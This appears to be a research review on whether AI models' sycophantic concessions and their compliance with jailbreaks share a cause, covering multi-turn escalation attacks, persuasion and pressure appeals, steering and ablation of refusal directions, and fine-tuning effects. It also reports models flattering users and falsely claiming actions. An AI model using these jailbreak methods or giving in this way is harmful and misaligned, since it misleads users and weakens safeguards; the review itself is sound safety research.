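Jailbreak researchers report very high success rates from escalating conversations. In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) moved gradually from milder requests to harmful ones and achieved an average success rate of 94% across seven widely used models. But escalation almost never worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Automating Deception* (2025), where the success rates were 0.20% for illegal requests and 0.00% for offensive ones.

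In *Safety Guardrails of Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Value-Driven Adversarial Prompting*, Luo, Wei and Li (2026) got the model to morally approve of a harmful task before performing it. Their attacks succeeded 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% without that step. This resembles a concession because the model endorses something it would normally reject. But the model approves of the same task it then performs, in the same reply, so nothing carries over from an earlier turn or another topic.

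In most jailbreaks, the earlier turns are about the same subject as the final request. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the email example. It tested models as customer-service agents for a shop, with a simulated user who tried to talk the agent into breaking a policy. In one version, the user first got help with an ordinary, permitted task unrelated to the later attack. This raised the failure rate by 17.01% on average across six models.

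The agents may have failed more often because a pleasant first exchange made them more trusting. But an agent also failed if it didn't reach the right final outcome, for instance by refusing a legitimate alternative the user asked for at the end. So the extra failures could include agents that had become too suspicious. The extra task also made the conversations longer, which gave the agents more to keep track of.

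Even so, the result is another reason to include a neutral exchange about sums in any test of concessions.

### Why high success rates are weak evidence of commitment

An attacker who sends eight messages gets eight chances. If a model has probability p of complying with each message, and earlier turns make no difference, the probability that it complies at least once in K messages is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

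If a model has a 10% chance of complying each time it is asked (p = 10%), the chance that it complies at least once in eight independent attempts (K = 8) is 57%. Someone comparing this with a single direct ask would see a rise from 10% to 57%, even though the model has not become more compliant.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how strong this effect can be. They gave Llama 2, an old open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, and used a judge model to rate how specific and convincing the replies were. The judge counted no successes when Llama 2 replied once to each request. When Llama 2 replied 100 times to each and the researchers picked out the worst reply, the judge counted successes on half of the requests. Each reply started from scratch, so no earlier reply could have influenced it.

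The choice of judge can matter even more. For one type of attack, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% when they counted every reply without typical refusal phrases as a success, and 2.7% when they used the same judge model. Many of the supposed successes didn't answer the request. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six ways of assessing harmfulness across 76 studies, so success rates from different papers may not measure the same thing.

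Many attacks also succeed on the first turn, before the model has conceded or agreed to anything, so commitment can't explain them. In *PsychJail* (2026), the median successful attack worked on its first turn. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three of the four successful attacks did too, although that study covered only 15 conversations.

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tracked compliance over five turns with requests for essays that argue against an established consensus. Models had written such an essay in 6% of conversations by the first turn, 22% by the second and 26% by the third. The last two turns together added about 2 percentage points. Compliance with requests for Holocaust denial stayed at or near 0% throughout.

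Most of the increase came from the first one or two follow-ups. If every exchange made a model more committed, later turns should have added more than they did. They may have added so little, though, because the easier conversations had already succeeded, leaving only topics on which the models would not comply.

Comparing long conversations with short ones is also misleading, because attackers usually stop when they succeed. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) generated 7,525 escalating attacks with a limit of eight turns. Of these, 69.6% succeeded. The successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while the failures used all eight. Among the 2,926 conversations that could be compared over a full six turns, only 21.9% succeeded. This lower rate doesn't show that long conversations make models safer, because the comparison leaves out attacks that succeeded and stopped earlier.

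Conversation length alone seems to have no consistent effect. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models factual yes-or-no questions after up to 20 earlier turns. Accuracy improved with length in all three models when the earlier turns were only procedural confirmations, but fell with length in one model when they were misleading. For jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *SoK* that how an attacker organises harmful intent across turns matters more than matched increases in length or in the number of queries.

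An attacker normally rewords the request after a refusal, so the version that finally works may be one the model would have accepted at the start. Success rates from full conversations therefore combine the effect of better wording with any effect of what the model has already said. Sending the final version alone, in a new conversation, would show how much the earlier turns contributed.

There is also some direct evidence against a lasting commitment. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) found that 26.5% to 37.5% of foot-in-the-door attacks that had succeeded at some point ended with a reply that did not count as a success, depending on the test set and the judge. Some of these reversals may be judging errors, and the attacker may have asked for something worse in the meantime. But a model that has complied with one harmful request evidently often does not comply with the next.

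### When the model refuses first

Refusals might carry over too. In the jailbreak study that Jordan cites, attempts were much less likely to succeed when the model refused at the start of the conversation. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) also treats a refusal as a sign that the attacker's latest turn has not helped.

A common cause could produce this pattern, since blatant requests and strict models both tend to lead to refusals throughout a conversation. Planted refusals avoid this problem. In the cybersecurity experiment from *Same Request, Different Boundary*, where the user repeated the same request, planted refusals lowered compliance about three times as much as planted acceptances raised it. So an earlier refusal can itself reduce later compliance, at least with a request the model has already refused.

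In Jordan's experiment, compliance with unrelated large requests fell in seven of the nine models. Refusal seems to have carried over between topics, but the change of subject may explain part of the drop, and the experiment included no unrelated harmless question for comparison.

Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, argues that models keep refusing partly to stay consistent with their earlier replies, and calls this effect "refusal inertia". To remove it, Cai started a new conversation for each attempt to make DeepSeek's chat model state a false fact. The simplest method succeeded for 48 of 50 facts within eight attempts.

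Cai takes this as support for refusal inertia, but the experiment had no comparison in which the model could see its earlier refusals. A one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would be enough to produce a 96% success rate after eight attempts. The experiment mainly shows that someone who keeps trying can get this model to state a falsehood. It provides little evidence about what the model would do next in the same conversation.

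A model that often refuses requests can still give in easily when someone disputes its answers. In *Who Flips?*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 41.3% of the coercive requests in the first stage, yet changed its answer 97.5% of the time under one kind of challenge in the second.

### Models that become warier

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, compared how two models respond to the same persistent attacker. They started with 466 medical questions that a patient might ask and that could lead to an unsafe answer. GPT-4o mini then played a user who kept pushing for three more turns, adapting to each reply. The table shows how often the answers were unsafe:

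| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The models were about equally safe at first, but by the fourth turn GPT-4.1 mini gave unsafe answers 19 times as often as Claude. Claude seems to have treated the user's persistence as a warning sign. It pointed out the user's manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies.

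GPT-4.1 mini's rate of unsafe replies more than doubled at the second turn and then stayed level, even though most of its conversations by then contained an unsafe reply. If each unsafe reply made the next more likely, the rate should have kept rising, unless the model would never have answered the remaining questions unsafely. In about half of the conversations, the attacker's second message did little more than restate the request, so asking again may have been enough to cause the increase.

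Both models are now old, and GPT-4o mini both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, which may have made the scores lenient. Claude's growing caution also depended on which model wrote the attacks. When another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, unsafe answers rose from 32.8% at the first turn to 49.4% at the second. Sheoran and Hao couldn't measure the later turns properly because that copy increasingly refused to write the messages.

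## Whether conceding and complying share a mechanism inside the model

Conversations alone rarely show why a model gave in. If a model concedes the sum and then helps with the email account, one internal process could have produced both replies, or two separate processes could have failed. Some researchers look for these processes by measuring and changing the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes.

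### Neurons, directions and steering

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the list has 1,536 numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, 28 in that model, and each layer adds to the numbers in the list. A *neuron* is a small unit within a layer. It computes one number from the current list, then adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that number.

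A *direction* is a pattern across the whole list. To find one for concessions, researchers record activations just before the model replies to pushback, average them separately for the conversations where it conceded and where it held firm, and subtract:

w = average before conceding − average before holding firm.

If the lists had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would matter. Researchers score a new conversation by multiplying its activations by w, number by number, and adding up the results, and a high score predicts a concession.

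Steering can add a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs. *Ablation* removes the part of the activations that lies along w, which in the two-number example means setting the first number to zero.

If a score computed from a model's activations predicts concessions, the activations contain information about what the model will do, but the model may not use that information. Steering and ablation can show that it does, as long as a random change of the same size doesn't have the same effect. Showing that conceding and complying share a mechanism would require one intervention that changes both.

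### Neurons linked to over-compliance

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a shared mechanism. The study covered six open models from Mistral, Google and Meta, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and started from wrong trivia answers rather than concessions or refusals.

The researchers asked each model every question 10 times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. To measure each neuron's contribution to the words that gave the answer, they divided the size of what the neuron added by the size of its layer's total output. For instance, a neuron that adds 0.2 to an output of size 10 contributes 2%.

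Gao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They call the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons (hallucination-associated neurons). These made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. Classifiers based on the selected neurons correctly judged 70–84% of trivia answers, compared with 56–68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons.

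The researchers then multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by a factor between 0, which switches them off, and 3. They gave the altered models four tests:

- questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers;
- questions accompanied by a passage of made-up facts;
- questions the model had answered correctly, followed by a user who doubted the answer;
- 390 harmful requests, each wrapped in a jailbreak template.

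Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The averages combine the four tests, so they don't show how much harmful compliance alone rose.

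The rise wasn't always steady. On the false-premise and jailbreak tests, some models' compliance dipped at intermediate factors. As the factor grew, Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, conceded to the doubting user more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that such strong changes may push activations outside the range the model normally works in.

They conclude that the H-neurons encode a general tendency to comply, even when that means being untruthful or unsafe. This is what we would expect if conceding and complying had a common cause. The link is more convincing because they chose the neurons using ordinary trivia questions, with no pushback and no harmful requests. The neurons also predicted wrong answers in the models before chat training, so the tendency may come from pretraining.

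However, the researchers changed all the selected neurons at once. If some of them affected only concessions and others only refusals, compliance would still rise on both tests. The jailbreak templates also complicate the result, because a model might have become more likely to follow the template's instructions but no more likely to grant a plain request about a neighbour's email.

### Would random neurons do the same?

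Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random neurons at recognising wrong answers, but they didn't compare the effects of changing each set's activity on the model's behaviour. Tripling the activity of any similar set of neurons might therefore disrupt refusals and make the model more compliant. Compliance tended to fall when they turned the H-neurons down, which is a reason to doubt this, since general damage would more naturally have the same effect in either direction.

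Later experiments give more reason for caution. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large, yet the paper reports that random neurons don't reproduce the effect. Its significance test compared the altered model only with the unaltered one.

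Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered Gemma's accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. In the medical model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with the neurons off and to 46.7% with their activity doubled. Accuracy fell both ways, which looks more like mild damage than like control over how often the model makes things up.

The choice of neurons is also partly arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had activity that closely tracked that of at least one neuron the classifier had left out. Another run could easily have picked the left-out neurons instead.

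*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found that changing random neurons shifted a model's output on medical questions by 0.008 on average. Changing selected neurons shifted it by 0.0042 more, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the difference could be zero.

The signal may also be specific to the type of question. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of task, including law, finance, moral judgement and code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task used for training but 0.563 on the others, only a little better than guessing. If these neurons reflected a general tendency to please, their activity should predict errors better on the other kinds of task.

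These follow-ups measured factual errors, not concessions or refusals, so they don't refute the original result. But they show why someone should repeat the four compliance tests with random neurons that are normally about as active as the H-neurons.

### Different kinds of agreement

If a single mechanism led the model to please the user, changing it should affect both flattery and false agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using simple facts and arithmetic. In one example, the user says 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The researchers used only questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so agreeing with the user's false claim counts as a concession.

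They found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in the early layers of Qwen3-30B and about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout.

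Steering along the direction for false agreement made the model accept false claims more often, but had little effect on praise or on agreement with true claims. Steering along the praise direction had little effect on agreement. The pattern held in two smaller models. So two behaviours that both please the user can have largely separate causes inside a model, and reducing a model's flattery wouldn't necessarily make it stick to 43.

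The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the user's claim is true, so part of the internal difference may reflect the model representing the claim as false. A model that concedes the sum might still represent 42 as wrong, like the people who give in to an interviewer without coming to believe what they say. The concession would then be weaker evidence that the model now treats the user's word about the neighbour as reliable.

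In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three possible motives for sycophancy. They instructed Gemma 2 to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and put each character in the same 948 social situations. A classifier given only the replies identified the motive 57.8% of the time, while one given the model's activations made no errors from layer 14 onward.

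Some of that difference is expected, because each character came with different instructions and the model's activations reflect its input. But a classifier identified the motive 96.7% of the time even when the pressure came only from the situation.

The detailed results support separate mechanisms less strongly than the abstract's phrase "distinct attention circuitry" suggests. The three motives shared a dominant direction and relied on mostly the same attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Removing the directions that Jain and colleagues found for each motive changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%. This looks more like variations on a common tendency than three independent mechanisms, although all three characters were agreeing with someone rather than granting a harmful request.

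### A direction for saying no

A direction that reduces sycophancy may also reduce agreement in general. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, had Llama 3 8B respond to users on both sides of 25 topics. On some matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took. Buchan then computed a direction by subtracting the average activations before agreement from those before disagreement, and steered the model with it.

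Where the model had agreed with both sides, steering reduced agreement by 88.9%, from a starting rate of 93.2%. It also reduced agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 14.3%, from a starting rate of 95.7%. The direction affected agreement with both sides much more, but it wasn't specific to sycophancy.

If an experimenter steers a model with such a direction and it then holds to 43 and refuses the email request more often, the model may simply have become more likely to say no, even though the result would look like a shared mechanism for pleasing the user.

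The same explanation could apply to the H-neurons. In all four of Gao and colleagues' tests, the compliant reply goes along with what the prompt says or asks. A better test would include questions where the reply that pleases the user is "no", such as "17 and 26 don't make 43, do they?" If turning up the H-neurons made models give more false "no" answers as well as more false "yes" answers, that would be better evidence of a tendency to please.

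Steering can also change refusals by accident. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Buchan, found that steering along directions meant for behaviours unrelated to safety could change how often jailbreaks succeed. The size of the change depended on how closely the direction lined up with the model's refusal direction. If the cosine between a sycophancy direction and the refusal direction were 0.3, moving the model's activations 10 units along the first would also move them 3 units along the second. An experimenter would therefore need to remove this overlap and see whether steering still changed both sycophancy and refusals.

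### Comparing failed refusals with sycophancy

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, compared the two failures more directly, mostly in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They grouped features of its activations into 270 clusters and gave each a label, such as "Legal-Moral Evaluation" or "Concrete Action Processing". They looked at which clusters were more active when the model refused a harmful request than when it complied, and which were more active when it gave independent feedback than when it was sycophantic.

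When the model helped with a harmful request, clusters associated with planning and carrying out actions were more active, and those associated with moral evaluation and refusal were less active. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward carrying out instructions. When the model gave sycophantic feedback, the change was broader and weaker, and included less activity in clusters for social norms and risk. They interpret this as a weakening of independent judgement.

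But the legal and moral cluster was less active in both failures, and both involved larger changes in clusters related to controlling behaviour than in those related to beliefs. The two failures could therefore partly share a cause, since a model with weak moral evaluation might both flatter and comply.

Adjusting the clusters linked to failed refusals raised the rate of correct refusals on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. Adjusting those linked to sycophancy lowered the rate of sycophantic feedback only from 59.1% to 57.3%. This suggests that refusal depends on something easier to locate and control than sycophancy does, at least in this model.

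The feedback test covers arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. A model that flatters a poet may still reject a wrong sum, so the test also doesn't show whether the model concedes to false claims. A more direct comparison would test the adjustment for refusals when a user insists on 42, and the adjustment for sycophancy when a user makes a harmful request.

### Looking for a direction for concessions

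Two papers by Aamir and Bin Adil, from September and November 2026, examine concessions to pushback specifically. For the September paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, they asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions and then disputed the answers in four ways, such as claiming expertise or acting upset. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%.

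The researchers compared concessions with held answers to the same question, so that the resulting direction would not merely separate easy questions from hard ones. In a pilot with 52 conversations, the direction seemed to work well, with an AUROC of 0.814. But with 1,536 numbers per conversation and so few conversations, almost any way of splitting the conversations into two groups will produce a direction that appears to separate the groups. When the researchers tested the direction on questions they had not used to find it, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

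With more data, the best directions reached only 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance for a usable direction. Their method perfectly distinguished conversations with pushback from those without, which is an easier task. So the small models showed at most a weak direction for conceding, although the relevant information might be elsewhere in the model or take a more complicated form.

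The later paper, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), tested eight models from the same two families, with up to 14 billion parameters. No model with 3 billion or fewer passed the 0.70 mark, while all three with 7 billion or more did. The researchers then ablated the direction in three models and counted how often each gave up a correct answer:

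| Model | AUROC of the direction | Concessions before ablation | Change after ablation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Ablation prevented about a quarter of Qwen 7B's concessions and had no clear effect on the other two models. The largest Qwen model also passed the threshold, at 0.720, but the researchers postponed ablating it to stay within their budget.

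Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that removing a direction makes a difference only if the direction predicts concessions well. Three models are too few to establish this, and the result for Qwen 1.5B is compatible with an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B. The Llama result rules out an effect of that size, though the software used for ablation made the model repeat itself in 13% of conversations. The experiment also did not test removing a random direction from Qwen 7B itself, which would have been a useful control.

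The direction could also partly reflect the wording of the pushback. Each question appeared only once with each type of pushback, so a concession and a held answer to the same question always followed different user messages. Comparing conversations within each type of pushback gave broadly similar directions, so wording is unlikely to explain everything.

Aamir and Bin Adil borrowed their method from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing a single direction stops models from refusing. Concessions evidently depend less on a single direction, since three quarters of them remained even in the model where ablation worked best.

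Neither paper tests refusals, but Qwen 7B would be a good model for such a test. An experimenter could ablate the concession direction and see whether the model complied with fewer harmful requests, then change its refusal direction and see whether it conceded less. If each intervention affected only the behaviour it targeted, a shared mechanism would be much less likely, at least for the part of each behaviour that these directions control.

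### What would show carry-over

A shared mechanism would be evidence that conceding and complying have a common cause, but it wouldn't show that conceding makes the model more compliant afterward. When Gao and colleagues amplified the H-neurons, they changed how the model processed all its input, whereas a concession only adds text to the transcript. To increase later compliance, that text would have to change the model's activations as it processes the email request, in a way that makes it more likely to help.

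An experimenter could check this by measuring the model's activations during the experiment with planted replies, in which the model either concedes or holds firm before the email request. A third copy of the conversation would put the request right after the model's first answer of 43, before any pushback. The experimenter would first find the model's refusal direction using unrelated requests, then record how strongly the activations point along it at the last word of the email request in each copy.

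With s for this refusal score, the effect of conceding rather than holding firm is

[s(after conceding) − s(before)] − [s(after holding firm) − s(before)].

The score before the pushback cancels out when the score after holding firm is subtracted from the score after conceding, but it is still worth recording. Suppose the score is 10 before the pushback, 8 after conceding and 12 after holding firm. The effect is −4, and comparing each later score with the first shows that conceding weakened refusal by 2 points and holding firm strengthened it by 2.

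A lower refusal score after a concession wouldn't be enough to show that conceding made the model more compliant, because the concession could shift the activations without affecting the reply. The experimenter would also need to count how often the model helped with and without a concession, then raise the refusal score in the conversations with a concession to its level in those without one. If this removed the extra compliance, and an equally large change along a random direction did not, the concession must have worked at least partly by weakening refusal.

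An experimenter would need to measure the model's assessment of harm separately from refusal, since models seem to encode the two separately. The refusal score could show a small shift even in a model that refuses the request every time, which counting replies alone would miss.

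## What training a model to please does to its refusals

Researchers also look for a common cause by fine-tuning a model on examples of flattery and agreement, then checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. If it becomes more sycophantic and refuses less, a general tendency to please may explain both changes.

Such an experiment can't show carry-over, because it changes the model itself rather than one transcript.

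Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also weaken refusals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, cite a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues in which training on Alpaca, a dataset of such instructions, made models more likely to give harmful answers. So if a model refuses less after sycophantic training, the extra training alone could be the cause.

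### Limiting how much sycophancy a model learns

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* partly addresses this problem by giving models the same sycophantic examples while controlling how much sycophancy they learn. It uses three Qwen3.5 models with about 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

Each model wrote a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many features, then identified the feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer. Steering confirmed that this feature affects behaviour. In the smallest model, adding it made 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent.

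The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 Alpaca examples. In some runs they added the feature to the model's activations throughout training and removed it afterward. This was meant to reduce sycophancy, since the weights need to change less if the added feature already supplies part of the sycophancy in the examples.

The paper explains this with a simplified formula. Let a₀ be the model's sycophancy before training, T the level the examples call for, and β the amount the researchers add. If w is the pull toward the examples and ρ is the model's resistance to change, the sycophancy that remains in the weights is

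a = [w(T − β) + ρa₀] / (w + ρ).

Suppose the model starts at 2, the target in the examples is 10, and w and ρ are equal. Ordinary training moves the model to 6. It ends at 4 if we add 4 during training, and at 8 if we subtract 4.

At moderate doses, the real models changed in the predicted directions. After ordinary sycophantic training, the largest model gave excessively flattering or validating answers to 345 of 400 test prompts. When the researchers added the feature during training, it gave such answers to 131, a drop of 53.5 percentage points.

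### Plain refusals barely changed

The researchers also gave the models 296 harmful requests. The largest model refused 237 of them after ordinary sycophantic training and 242 after training with the added feature, a gain of 1.7 points. In the smallest model, adding the feature reduced sycophancy by 43.0 points but also reduced refusals by 7.1 points. Subtracting the feature during training made all three models more sycophantic without consistently making them refuse less.

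Even the small increase in refusals in the largest model may be unrelated to sycophancy. The researchers repeated the training with three random features per model, and some of these raised refusals at least as much as the sycophancy feature did.

This is fairly strong evidence that no single tendency drives both behaviours. The largest model had failed to refuse 59 of the harmful requests, so it had room to improve, yet a very large drop in sycophancy led to only five more refusals.

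Before any of this training, the same model had refused 263 requests. Sycophantic training reduced its refusals by about 26, and most of that loss remained when the model learned much less sycophancy. Some of the loss may come from the Alpaca examples, which made up half of the training data. The study didn't include a model trained only on those examples, which would have shown how much they contributed.

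### Refusals under pressure

The results were different when the researchers added a short appeal to each harmful request. Each appeal urged the model to answer and either praised it, asked for its trust, expressed dependence on it or anticipated disappointment. The table shows how often each model refused. The last row for each model used a larger dose of the feature than the 5 units used in the results above.

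| Model | Training | Plain request | Request with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 41.9% | 65.2% |
| 2B | Sycophantic | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| 2B | Sycophantic, feature added | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| 9B | None | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| 9B | Sycophantic | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 9B | Sycophantic, feature added | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| 35B | None | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| 35B | Sycophantic | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| 35B | Sycophantic, feature added | 85.8% | 90.5% |

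Sycophantic training lowered refusal under pressure by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points in the three models. Adding the feature reversed more than half of this loss in the 9B model and about 95% in the 35B model. With the feature added, the 2B model refused more often than it had before training.

Before the sycophantic training, pressure made all three models refuse more, which fits the idea that pressure arouses suspicion. Afterward, it made the two larger models refuse less. Training a model to please may therefore have little effect on how it judges a plain harmful request but change how it responds to a user who pleads. A request that follows an argument about a sum could fall between a plain request and a pleading one, because the user has been insistent but hasn't pleaded for help with the email account.

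The pressure also included an explicit request not to refuse. A model trained on sycophantic answers might follow that instruction more readily without becoming more responsive to the user's disappointment. Each request was made in a separate conversation, so no earlier concession could have influenced the reply.

### How far to trust the recovery

The paper doesn't give the topics of the 1,000 sycophantic training answers. Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of request the researchers used to find the feature, and they made up 57 of the 400 prompts in the sycophancy test. If the training answers had a similar mix, about 143 responded to harmful requests, and some of those may have taught the models to help with such requests.

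The loss of refusals would be much less surprising if the training included direct help with harmful requests. It probably didn't include much, because plain refusals fell by only 8 or 9 points in the larger models and not at all in the smallest. But even a few such examples would make it harder to attribute the loss to flattery and agreement alone.

The paper also reports no results for random features on the pressure test, so the recovery lacks an important control. At high doses, random features reduced the 35B model's sycophancy as much as the chosen feature did, and the model's recovery came from a dose of 30. Almost any large disturbance during training might have stopped the model from learning to give in.

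The paper describes its revised training recipes as exploratory, and it used one random seed for training. In the 2B model, plain refusals were about 35% at a dose of 5 and 76% at a dose of 10, so a different choice of dose could have led to a different conclusion. The added feature also raised plain refusals in that model more than refusals under pressure, so its effect isn't specific to pressure.

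The difference in the 35B model is too consistent to be noise in the test, though. The versions with and without the added feature both refused 235 of the plain requests. Under pressure, only the version without the feature gave harmful help with 54 of these, and there were none where only the version with the feature did. The training did make this model more resistant to pressure, even if reduced sycophancy wasn't the reason.

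### Warmth and refusals

A model can also become more sycophantic without any training on sycophantic answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. When a user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

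The warm models also made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no belief, so much of this 11-point increase isn't sycophancy. The users' false beliefs seem to account for roughly the other 4 points. Training three of the models on a cold, concise style didn't cause the same loss of accuracy, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors.

The warm models refused plain harmful requests about as often as the originals. Similarly, a change in sycophancy had little effect on the Qwen models' refusals of such requests. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't report testing harmful requests combined with emotional pressure, where the Qwen models changed most.

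Cheung and Yang found that a similar kind of warmth training raised the success rate of jailbreaks in two of four small open models. In a separate experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on empathetic conversations raised the rate from 40% to 75%.

Warmth doesn't have to weaken refusals, however. When Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant responded warmly while calming things down, jailbreaks in all four models succeeded less often than they had before training. Rewriting only the users' messages also recovered much of the lost safety, but didn't make the models warmer.

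The researchers had chosen disagreeable users because those users gave the best result in a pilot that ran the same jailbreak test on one of the models. The other three models provide better evidence because they played no part in that choice. Models may learn when to give in partly from the kinds of users they see in training. If so, examples in which a rude user insists the answer is 42 and the assistant politely keeps to 43 could also help with refusals, though nobody in these studies trained a model on such examples.

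### Training models to comply with harm

If the same tendency makes a model grant harmful requests and accept falsehoods, training it to grant more harmful requests should also make it accept more falsehoods. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, provide some evidence on this from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made each model comply with harmful requests in three ways: training it to copy harmful answers, rewarding it for harmful answers of its own, and removing its refusal direction from the weights.

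They then asked about things that don't exist and counted how often the models answered as if they did:

| Version | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Copied harmful answers | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| Rewarded for harmful answers | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 75.5% | 12.5% |
| Rewarded for harm, then for admitting limits | 78.8% | 2.0% |

Both kinds of harmful training made the models accept nearly everything. The rewarded models also claimed to have done things they had no way of doing. At first sight, this looks like a general tendency to say yes, as the work on H-neurons suggested.

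By contrast, removing Llama's refusal direction raised its compliance with harmful requests from 23.3% to 77.6% in a separate test, yet the model accepted slightly fewer nonexistent things than before. Llama, at least, can become less likely to refuse harmful requests without becoming less likely to reject false premises. The harmful training may have damaged both because every example rewarded answering rather than saying no.

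Kabir and Tiganj also tried to undo the false acceptance. They took the models they had rewarded for harmful answers and briefly rewarded them, on 16 training prompts, for admitting when they couldn't fulfil a request. Llama's false acceptance fell from 97.0% to 2.0%, but its harmful compliance fell only from 80.7% to 75.6%. Qwen's harmful compliance barely changed.

A model that accepts a nonexistent thing as real isn't conceding an obvious falsehood, since no one has disputed its answer and it may be unable to detect that the thing is made up. In a closer test, a user would insist to the same versions of Llama that 17 plus 26 is 42.

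The rewarded models also kept much of their ability to recognise harm. When Kabir and Tiganj asked them to judge the harmful requests instead of answering them, they still answered that a safe assistant should refuse. Asking Qwen to reflect on safety before answering lowered its average harmfulness score from 5.00 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale. The models had helped with requests that they could still identify as ones to refuse, just as a model that concedes the sum may still represent 43 as correct.

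### Whether one kind of training fixes both

*Consistency training* trains a model to copy its own good behaviour. Researchers record its reply to a plain question, add something to the question that shouldn't matter, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer, and train the model to give the same reply. The method can also teach a model to refuse a harmful request inside a jailbreak if it already refuses the plain request.

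Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested both uses at Google DeepMind. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on jailbreak examples cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. After training on sycophancy examples, the model resisted a wrong suggestion on 89.2% of questions, up from 86.0%.

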